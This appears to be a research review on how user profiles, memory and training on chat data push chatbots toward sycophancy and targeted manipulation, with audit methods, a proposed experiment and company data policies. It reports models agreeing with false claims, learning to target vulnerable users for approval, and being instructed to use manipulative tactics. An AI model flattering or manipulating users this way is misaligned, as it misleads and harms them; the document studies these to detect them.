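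The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each value, one copy's judge stressed that value and another's stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the copies trained to show the values and 36.93% in the copies trained against them, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral judge, inappropriate agreement was 37.89%, so stressing the values raised it by only about two points. The gap between the two copies was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

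The gap was 1.66 points at step 500 and still widening when training ended, so longer training might have produced a larger one. But the researchers had looked for values that would cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can teach a model to give in, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

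### A paragraph about the user

To study the effect of context, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages from 953 invented users. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message to suit one user and to make disagreement awkward. In one, a student claims that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The student half-remembers the statistic from an advocacy group, has built an application essay around it, and has three days until the deadline.

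The researchers gave 14 models these messages, preceded by different kinds of material. The table shows how each kind changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points.

| Material before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different user | +0.35 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The same user's earlier conversations | +1.70 |
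| A very different user's earlier conversations | +2.2 |
| Same user's profile, then the maths and science conversation | +2.42 |
| Same user's profile, then the same user's conversations | +3.53 |

The matched profile raised the average agreement rate from about 22% to 29%. All 14 models agreed more with it, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were given the same profiles, so this variation must come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them. If so, the effect depends on both context and training, because training determines how a model responds to a profile.

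Comparing the 6.97 points from a profile with the 2.95 from grading doesn't show which matters more, because the first figure comes from 14 finished models and the second from short training runs on a single small one.

How users presented their claims affected the models' agreement more than the profile did. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who invited disagreement.

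None of the messages in the test set makes a claim that is simply correct, so the results can't show whether a profile worsens a model's judgement or makes it agree more with everything, including what is true. The invented users also express themselves more clearly than most real people. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have made them less likely to agree with the user.

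### Real chats from 38 people

Jain and colleagues used real conversations from 38 students, who chatted with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Readers had blamed the poster in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's chats, or with a memory profile that a model had condensed from those chats. Changes are in percentage points.

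| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the full conversations behind it, even though it can't have contained more information. The most likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the chats did not. Jain and colleagues also suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. The Meta results fit this explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro received a profile without such an instruction there and became only about two points more sycophantic, compared with 45 here. The tasks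 also differed, though, and the students' models had to answer in at most 75 words, which leaves little room for tactful criticism.

The results were different for political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's chats. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, the chats made no significant difference. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the more closely its explanations matched them. Explanations for students whose views it had described very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher than those for students whose views it couldn't guess.

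This kind of mirroring does depend on user modelling. It may also be harder for users to notice than flattery, because the model explains the subject from their point of view without ever expressing agreement. However, with only 38 students and two models, the size of the effect is uncertain, and students whose politics are easy to guess may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Agreeing with this person, or with anyone?

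Several results suggest that much of the added agreement is a general reaction to being given information about a user. In the Meta study, another user's conversations increased agreement slightly more than the user's own. Jain and colleagues found that even conversations unrelated to the students, made up of factual questions and writing tasks, increased sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. How well a model captured a student's personality was not significantly associated with how far its responses favoured that student in a conflict.

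Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They repeated 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers, asking each with 20 different user profiles. In 57.8% of cases, at least three-quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. Sycophancy was specific to particular profiles, appearing with no more than a quarter of them, in only 5.5% of cases. The remaining 36.7% fell in between.

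The 5.5% is probably lower because of how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose half of all questions cause sycophancy with 18 out of 20 profiles, and the other half with only two. If each question is tried once with a random profile, 90% of the sycophantic answers will come from the first half. The figure therefore fairly describes sycophantic answers, but it may considerably underestimate how many questions lead a model to flatter only certain people.

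There is also direct evidence that the content of a profile matters. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers also reversed. In the Meta study, a profile of the wrong user had almost no effect, which suggests that not just any description of a person makes models more agreeable.

These findings can be reconciled. To take a user's side, a model has to know which side that is, but a single line in a profile can supply this without the detailed understanding that might come from months of conversation. The Meta team's wrong profiles were also as different as possible from the right ones in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. A model that reads a profile of a retired farmer and then a message from an anxious schoolgirl may well ignore the profile. Using the profile of a broadly similar person would better test whether the finer details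 matter.

The Meta study also compared how much models agreed with users who seemed to want validation and with other users. Two AI judges rated how strongly each user's profile suggested a wish for validation. When models weren't given the profiles, they agreed slightly less with the validation-seekers. When they were, this difference disappeared. The profiles may therefore have had a slightly stronger effect on validation-seekers, but this is far from the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced by training on approval. The comparison wasn't planned in advance, and the result may only reflect differences in the questions the two groups received.

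If this reading is right, a model that gets better at modelling individuals won't necessarily flatter them more, because rough information about a user is enough to produce crude agreement. Better modelling would matter more where a model has to infer a user's views before it can shift its answers towards them, as with the students' politics.

### Other ways a profile distorts answers

Wang and colleagues found that memory and user profiles can also lead models to bring up personal details for no reason. When a retired policeman asked Claude Haiku 4.5 what GDP measures, the model explained that GDP shows an economy's health much as crime statistics show a city's safety.

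Profiles also narrowed the advice people received. The researchers collected all the suggestions that models made in answer to each of 100 open questions, and marked which ones would be useful to a given user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a profile, but only 34.2% with one. The suggestions it dropped varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, often in line with stereotypes. This may steer people more than open flattery does, because they can't consider options they never hear about. But part of the drop is an intended result of personalisation, since a shorter list that suits the user can be more helpful than a complete one.

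Memory systems cause similar problems. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four ways of storing and retrieving memories, using 1,700 items based on long dialogues. The items test whether a model brings up irrelevant memories, repeats itself, or gives in to the user. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. More than half of the items measure repetition, so the overall scores only partly reflect sycophancy.

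The separate sycophancy scores run from 0 (the model always gives in) to 100 (it never does). When users got a fact wrong, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. For these two models, elaborate systems that build a picture of the user did about as badly on facts as plain retrieval of old messages, which again suggests that how detailed the picture is matters less than whether the model has one. For two Qwen models, however, the elaborate systems did clearly worse than plain retrieval.

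The benchmark also tests false memories. The woman might say, "As I told you, my sister promised to pay for the carer", when she had never mentioned it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 on such items without memory and no more than 27 with it. Memory made the model more likely to accept the false claim, even though a record of what the user has said should make such mistakes easier to catch.

Hu and colleagues looked inside the models for causes of the errors and found that, per token, the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved material even when nothing they had stored was relevant. The attention result doesn't prove that the memories caused the errors, but a system that always supplies personal material makes it hard for the model to leave that material out.

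### Adapting the style without changing the verdict

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or withholding the profile when a question calls for correction. Withholding it is the simplest remedy, but such questions are hard to recognise in advance. A request for help with an essay may not look like a question of fact until somebody checks a statistic in the essay.

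Wang and colleagues had the model consider whether it needed the personal information before it answered. This worked well for irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding them rose from 21.5 to 81.0 out of 100. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 when it had no personal information. It is apparently much harder for a model to stop siding with a user whose views it knows than to stop mentioning irrelevant details about them. The sycophancy score also penalises drifting towards a user's preferences even when they are legitimate, so a perfect score wouldn't always be desirable.

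Hu and colleagues tested five ways to filter or condense memories before the model used them. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20%, often made models worse, by up to 8.5%, on a separate test of how accurately they remembered users. The methods that preserved this accuracy improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

Developers could also act during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

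$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example, where agreement earned 1 and correction 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the unearned advantage of agreeing. The penalty doesn't change any other rewards, so a model could still learn to be warm or brief. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

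Jain and colleagues argue that personalised advice should consider how users see themselves and still challenge them, as a good therapist does. They suggest that a system could compare its answer with one written without the user's context, and treat a large difference as a possible sign of sycophancy. In a stricter design, which none of these researchers tested, the model would reach its conclusion before seeing the user's preferences, then use them only to choose the wording.

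Tone and judgement may be hard to separate in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Some personal facts, such as a user's habit of always giving in, should change the model's judgement, while a dislike of criticism should change only its wording. A system would have to distinguish these two kinds of fact, which profiles usually list together.

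## Tests that could detect harmful modelling of users

A chatbot that treats only a few of its users badly can look safe in any test that reports an average. Suppose that 2% of users encounter harmful behaviour, such as flattery that keeps them from seeking help, in half of their conversations, and everyone else encounters it in 1% of theirs. If all users have the same number of conversations, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, or about 2%. A chatbot that behaved harmfully in 2% of its conversations with each user would get the same score.

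Checking a small random sample of users can easily miss the harm. If the affected group makes up 2% of users and an auditor picks 50 users, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the auditor reads only one conversation from each user, the chance of seeing no harmful conversation rises to about 60%, because half of the group's conversations are fine. If one does turn up, it will probably look like an isolated mistake.

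An auditor who knows which users are affected needs to check far fewer conversations. Suppose the rate was 1% for everybody before a round of training and the average rose to 1.98% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 2,400 conversations with each version of the model. If the conversations came only from affected users, about 15 with each version would be enough. If the rate had instead been 2% for everybody before training, the average would hardly have changed.

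An auditor who searches for the affected group may find one by chance. Li and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups can produce unreliable findings unless researchers design them well. If an auditor compares 40 groups that don't really differ, using a 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, assuming the comparisons are independent. A sensible precaution is to look for groups that seem affected in half of the data, then test those groups in the other half.

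### Changing only the user's profile

A paired-profile test gives a model the same question with different descriptions of the user. If the answers differ by more than the model's usual random variation, the description must have caused the difference.

In one of the more thorough tests of this kind, Wang and colleagues asked models each question in four ways: with no personal information, with a user profile, with memories of earlier conversations, and with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession and mental health. The memories were about related subjects but never contained the answer, so a model couldn't do better by looking it up. Across 13 models, personal information worsened scores by an average of 45.9% for irrelevant personal references, 41.7% for narrowed advice and 61.7% for sycophancy.

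They also measured which users lose out when a model narrows its advice. For a given suggestion, the measure is

$$D=E_a-E_{\text{other}}$$

Here *E*ₐ is the share of users with attribute *a* who would find the suggestion useful but don't get it, and *E*_other is the same share for everyone else. If a model failed to suggest asking for a pay rise to 70% of the women who could use the advice and 40% of the men, *D* would be 0.3. Wang and colleagues treat a large *D* as evidence that the attribute caused the omission. But their user profiles differ in many ways at once. Older users, for example, also tend to have different jobs. To isolate one attribute, a tester has to change only that line of the profile.

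A tester could keep the message about the sisters' quarrel the same and change only whether the profile describes the woman as lonely. The modelling is harmful if the model encourages her to phone her sister when she has plenty of friends but to rely on the chatbot when she doesn't. Other differences in its advice might be appropriate, so experts would have to decide before seeing the results which ones are acceptable.

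The method's main weakness is that the tester must guess which attribute matters. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target users who liked red, a preference that testers would be unlikely to check. The paired conversations also stop being matched after the first reply, because the user's next message depends on what the model has just written.

### Auditing the kinds of conversation used in training

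Standard benchmarks missed the targeted manipulation in those simulations because the benchmark prompts lacked the cues that triggered it. An audit can avoid this by testing the trained model on new conversations that resemble the training data, with the same mix of topics and the same notes about users. People or another model then grade the answers for harm.

Auditors should concentrate on the answers that earn the highest rewards, because training reinforces whatever those answers have in common. Suppose that 2% of all answers are harmful, but 20% of the top 5% by reward are. Fifty answers picked at random would contain one harmful answer on average, while fifty from the top 5% would contain ten. Auditors can use this method without knowing which users are at risk, and checking which users received the harmful answers may then reveal what the model is responding to.

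Old logs are of limited use for these tests because they record how users reacted to an earlier model's answers. To test a conversation beyond the model's first reply, the auditor needs either new volunteers or simulated users, and simulated users may not reward the same things as real ones. The grader can also miss the same subtle manipulation that the training data filter missed.

### Comparing versions before and after training

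If a company keeps a copy of its model from before a round of training on user data, it can give both versions the same tests. This is the most direct way to find out what the training did, provided nothing else changed. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included other changes as well, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of training on user data.

Outsiders can compare only released models, which usually differ in many ways. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successive models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, more than its predecessor did.

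Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), by contrast, found no significant increase over earlier models in how effectively Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people. Both findings can be true, because Kowal and colleagues tested the model's willingness to persuade and Google tested its effect on people. A comparison of versions can miss a serious change in behaviour that it doesn't measure. For example, neither test would reveal that a model had learned to flatter lonely users without being asked.

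Companies also have to decide when to repeat their tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for handling severe risks, requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, Google considers factors such as a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks after a training run. Training on users' approval could teach a model to target vulnerable users without raising any of those scores. Google also monitors models after release and may run lighter versions of its risk tests, so it might still catch the change.

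Frequent updates make full testing harder. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, and no company could run a trial with thousands of people that often. A company could run automated paired-profile tests on every version and save human trials for large changes or an accumulation of small ones.

### Reading the model's guesses about a user

Probes, which read a model's estimates of a user's attributes from its internal activity, can also help compare versions of the model. The tester needs conversations with users whose attributes, such as loneliness, are known. If a probe detects loneliness much better in the new version than in the old one, and the improvement isn't due to wording alone, training has probably made that information more available to the model. The tester should train a separate probe for each version, since a probe that worked on the old version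 may fail on the new one only because the information is stored differently.

Noticing that someone is lonely isn't harmful, and a good adviser would notice too. The more important test is to change the model's guess about the user and see whether its advice gets worse. When Holmov and colleagues changed Llama's guess about users' intentions, the model refused far fewer harmful requests. If changing the guess about loneliness makes the new version of a model discourage contact with friends, but doesn't have that effect on the old version, training has probably taught the model to use that guess harmfully. But probes find only attributes somebody has thought to look for, and outsiders can't use them on commercial models whose internal activity is private.

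### Trials with real people over weeks

None of these methods measures what happens to people. Li and colleagues warn that a system may be unsafe for long-term use even if every sampled answer is acceptable, because a series of individually reasonable replies can push someone in a bad direction. They also point out that a user who becomes more isolated may be using the chatbot because of that isolation. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the chatbot deals with this second problem.

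A trial can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose a new version makes 2% of its users 10 points lonelier on a 0 to 100 scale and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 157,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A trial of only the affected group would need about 63 people per version. Researchers would need to screen about 6,300 people to find those 126, which is still far fewer than the 314,000 needed for the full trial. But they can screen for the group only if they already know what its members have in common.

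Asking participants whether they liked the chatbot won't reveal the harm either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. A long trial should therefore measure outcomes outside the chat, such as how often people see their friends, what they spend, and whether they later regret a decision.

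### Searching real conversations

Companies can look for rare harms in far more conversations than any trial could produce. This scale matters because even the most common severe risk in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude was so rare that at least 95% of random samples of 50 conversations would contain no case. To protect privacy, companies can have a model read the conversations and report only labels and totals, so that staff never see what individual users wrote.

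When harm is this rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 1,500 harmful conversations and about 15,000 harmless ones out of 1.5 million. Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, so they would need a second check. Privacy rules can also make harm harder to detect if they suppress results for small groups, since the affected users may be one of those groups.

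Chat logs also rarely show what people did afterwards. A change in the rate of harm after an update could reflect a change in who uses the chatbot or what they ask, unless the company assigned the versions at random.

### What developers and public bodies test now

Google's framework for severe risks includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe additional harm is likely. Google calls this threshold exploratory. The April 2026 version adds a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm, for some other risks, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

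The framework also classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. But nobody is misusing a model that learns to flatter vulnerable users because they press thumbs-up.

Akbulut and colleagues explain how Google tested Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in Britain, the United States and India gave their view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then discussed it for at least five turns with a model that had hidden instructions to favour one side. One group's model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another group's model had the same kind of goal but was not told to use these tactics, and was told not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign or try the supplement.

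In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. The model usually changed more minds than the cards on finance and policy. It did worse on health, where, without the instruction to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests one subject in one country can therefore learn little about other subjects or countries.

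This test is more demanding than a benchmark because it measures what real people believe and do. But the model had a hidden goal in both groups, so the study can't show how often an ordinary chatbot manipulates people. The model also had no long history of each participant, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

Other developers vary in how much attention they give to manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate part on manipulation, which covers independent external testing. OpenAI, however, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political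 campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped produce some of the best measurements of persuasion, in the British experiments with political issues and the later comparison with expert debaters. Neither used conversations from deployment. Anthropic's analysis of Claude used such conversations, but it doesn't compare models with different training.

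No developer appears to have published a manipulation test that compares a model trained on user conversations with an otherwise identical one that wasn't. Meta's experiment with heart reactions came closest, but it measured hearts and answer quality, not changes in belief or harm to particular groups.

### The direct experiment

A direct experiment would start with three copies of one open model. One trains on dialogues written by paid annotators, another on deployment conversations with the links between users and their histories shuffled, and the third on the same conversations with the links intact. Each copy gets the same amount of text, on roughly the same subjects, and learns to predict both the users' messages and the better answers.

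In the linked data, each training example consists of one user's earlier conversations followed by a later one. In the shuffled data, the later conversation follows a different user's history, so the woman's account of the quarrel might come after a student's chemistry questions. Both datasets contain the same conversations. If the copy trained on linked data does better, the advantage must come from seeing which conversations belong to the same person, or from chance differences between training runs. Researchers can account for chance by training each copy several times.

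A model trained only on mismatched histories will learn to ignore them, so the linked copy might score higher only because shuffling made the other copy worse at using histories. Comparing both with the annotator-trained copy would show whether this happened. Researchers should also swap histories only between people who write in the same language and have similar interests. Otherwise, the linked copy could gain an advantage just by learning that people who wrote in Portuguese yesterday will probably do so today.

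To test prediction, researchers would recruit perhaps 1,000 people whose conversations appear in none of the training sets. These people would donate their chat histories, fill in questionnaires about their views, and report two weeks later what they had done about a decision they had been discussing. Each copy would predict a person's answers and decision with no chat history, with that person's history, and with someone else's. Researchers would compare each copy's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, a simple word-counting program, and people's own earlier answers.

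To test attitude change, researchers would randomly assign other new people to talk to one of the three copies, either with or without giving it access to the person's history. Participants would rate their views from 0 to 100 before the conversation, right after it and a month later. Some would discuss public policies. Others would discuss a minor personal decision they hadn't yet made, because a person's history may matter more for such decisions.

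| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both copies trained on deployment conversations beat the annotator-trained copy by the same amount | Real conversations teach a general skill, and linking them to users adds nothing |
| The linked copy does best, but only when it has the person's own history | Training on linked conversations teaches a model to use what it knows about someone |
| The linked copy does best even without a history | It has learned to pick up more from the current conversation |
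| The linked copy predicts people better but doesn't change more minds | Better modelling doesn't necessarily lead to better steering |
| The copies trained on deployment conversations change more minds but don't predict people better | They have learned arguments or a style that works on most people |
| All three copies do equally well | This kind of training adds little, at least for a model of this size |

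The last result would be convincing only if the experiment were large enough to rule out a difference that mattered, and it would apply only to learning by prediction. The targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations came from rewarding approval, so researchers would need to train further copies with a reward based on users' ratings and test them the same way. Both rounds should include the paired-profile tests, because a model could pass every test of average persuasion and still exploit a few people.

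### Cost and ethics

The test of attitude change would probably cost more than the training, at least for a small model. Suppose that participants' final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their initial ratings. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two groups would then require about 6,300 people in each group. Six groups would need about 38,000 people, which would cost $190,000 at an assumed $5 per person. Testing whether a history helps one copy a point more than it helps another would take about twice as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments were about that large, so this is feasible for a large company or a public institute.

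Suitable data may be harder to get than funding. Public collections contain few users with long conversation histories. Companies have such histories for millions of users but usually keep them private. A company could run the training itself and let outside researchers carry out the tests, or researchers could pay volunteers to donate their histories. However, volunteers can't consent for the people they write about. Someone who had described a quarrel with their sister, for example, would be donating a one-sided account of it without her agreement.

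The test of attitude change also requires trying to influence people who may not know which way the model is pushing them. Akbulut and colleagues used made-up supplements, investment funds and charities so that nobody would suffer real losses. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and in writing, then quizzed participants to check that they had understood. A review committee chaired by independent academics supervised the study. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the beliefs their model had induced, which makes such experiments easier to defend. But correcting someone's beliefs doesn't undo an angry message they have already sent to a sister, so the personal decisions should be ones people can easily reverse, and the model should argue only for options participants were already considering.

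People in a crisis or with a serious dependence on chatbots shouldn't take part in the test of attitude change. This protects them but excludes some of the people harmful modelling is most likely to hurt. To check for harm to this group, researchers could have clinicians assess each copy's replies to realistic invented messages, without showing the replies to anyone at risk.

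## Rules and controls on the use of conversation data

A company doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to train a model on its users' conversations. Its own policies set most of the limits, and privacy law and the EU's AI Act add others. Nearly all of these rules protect data about individuals rather than limit what a model learns about people in general.

### What companies do by default

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American developers. According to a summary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all six trained their models on users' chats, and some offered no way to opt out.

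The table shows the rules for personal accounts, taken from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), and help pages from Microsoft and xAI (2025).

| Company | Date of policy | Trains on consumer chats? | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 March 2026; help page from December 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Data controls in settings, or the privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
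| Anthropic | 28 August 2025; privacy policy updated 8 July 2026 | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Privacy settings | Up to 5 years for training; otherwise a standard 30-day period |
| Google | 27 March and 5 May 2026 | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months unless changed; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| Meta | April 2025, clarified 27 March 2026 | Yes | Objection form for people in the EU | Its summary of training data gives no period |
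| Microsoft | Copilot app released 18 August 2026 | No | Not needed | Users can delete their history |
| xAI | 12 May 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | "Improve the model" in settings | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

Microsoft's new promise covers only "foundation models", the large general models behind the product. In the older Copilot app, Microsoft trains on chats unless the user opts out.

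Anthropic moved in the other direction. Before its 2025 change, it trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). It then showed existing users a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they couldn't keep using Claude without making a choice. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler calls it an opt-out system because training goes ahead unless the user disables the setting. The change applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic says it doesn't use the data to build profiles of people or to sell them anything.

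Business customers get more protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI leave their conversations out of training by default, and Microsoft has a similar rule for its workplace Copilot. The conversations used in training therefore come mostly from people using a chatbot for themselves, who are also the most likely to discuss their personal lives. But companies sometimes still keep business data that they don't train on. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several business customers.

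Opting out protects feedback least, and this is the most important gap because ratings are the most direct material for training with reward. xAI may train on feedback from users who have opted out. If a Gemini user turns off Keep Activity but sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, which it may use to improve its models. There are also smaller gaps. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety filters to train its safety models, whatever the user's setting. In some regions outside the EU and Britain, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out.

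Outsiders can't easily check any of this. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that there is "very little transparency" about how companies clean chats before training. Products can also collect far more than users expect. Axios describes a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (now SpaceXAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. In July 2026, the company promised to delete all user data uploaded by then.

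### Advertisements, trackers and a bankruptcy

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. For example, a user who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups and ads for boots (Meta, 2025). The company doesn't base ads on conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, religion and politics, but its list doesn't include family quarrels, debt or loneliness. iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads* reports that users can opt out only by not using Meta's AI, and that the change doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

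The data can include information about people who never used the chatbot. Naidu (2025) points out in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If the woman in the running example pastes her sister's messages into Meta AI, the company may train on them and, in principle, use them to choose what the sister sees on Instagram.

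OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with some American users of its free and Go plans, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests sponsored ads in ChatGPT for free US users*. In May, OpenAI announced plans to expand the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, OpenAI uses past chats and ad responses only if the user has turned on personalised ads.

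OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. If so, the system that selects ads models users, and the ads steer them. But OpenAI still has a reason to prefer a chatbot that keeps people talking, because longer conversations offer more chances to show ads.

Companies decide separately whether to train on chats and whether to use them for advertising. In its new Copilot app, Microsoft doesn't train foundation models on chats but may use chat history and saved memories to personalise ads, unless the user turns this off. Google trains on Gemini chats but doesn't currently use them to show ads. Claude has no ads, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

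Other companies may also receive parts of a conversation. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine chatbot services on the web, and eight of their Android apps, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid. Every service used at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on material from conversations, such as links, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a persistent identifier for the user.

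Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* describes the tests, run in Spain in May 2026. Five websites, including those of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, passed on conversation links. On some services, anyone with the link could read the whole exchange. When users opened a shared Grok conversation, the site sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok. The researchers found no evidence that the recipients had read any conversations. Still, a title such as "Sister refuses to help with Mum" reveals a good deal by itself, and opting out of training doesn't stop a tracker from receiving it.

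A company's promises about user data can also outlast the company. Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale of its users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the result that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

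American bankruptcy law provides some protection for personal data when a bankrupt company wants to sell it. If the company's privacy policy forbids transferring the data, section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale only if it is consistent with that policy, or if a court approves it after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. This restriction does not apply if the policy already allows the data to be transferred in a sale of the business.

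### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. This rule, known as purpose limitation, mainly restricts companies that want to use old chats in a new way, and does less to restrict those that list training as a purpose from the start. Google's listed purposes include improving its services, developing new ones and personalising them, which together cover most things a company might want to do with a chat.

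Article 6 requires a legal basis for each use. For training, Google and xAI (2025) rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). This basis doesn't require consent, but the use must be necessary and users' own interests must not outweigh the company's. Google relies on consent for its Memory feature, so in Europe it asks users' permission for Memory but not for training on what they wrote.

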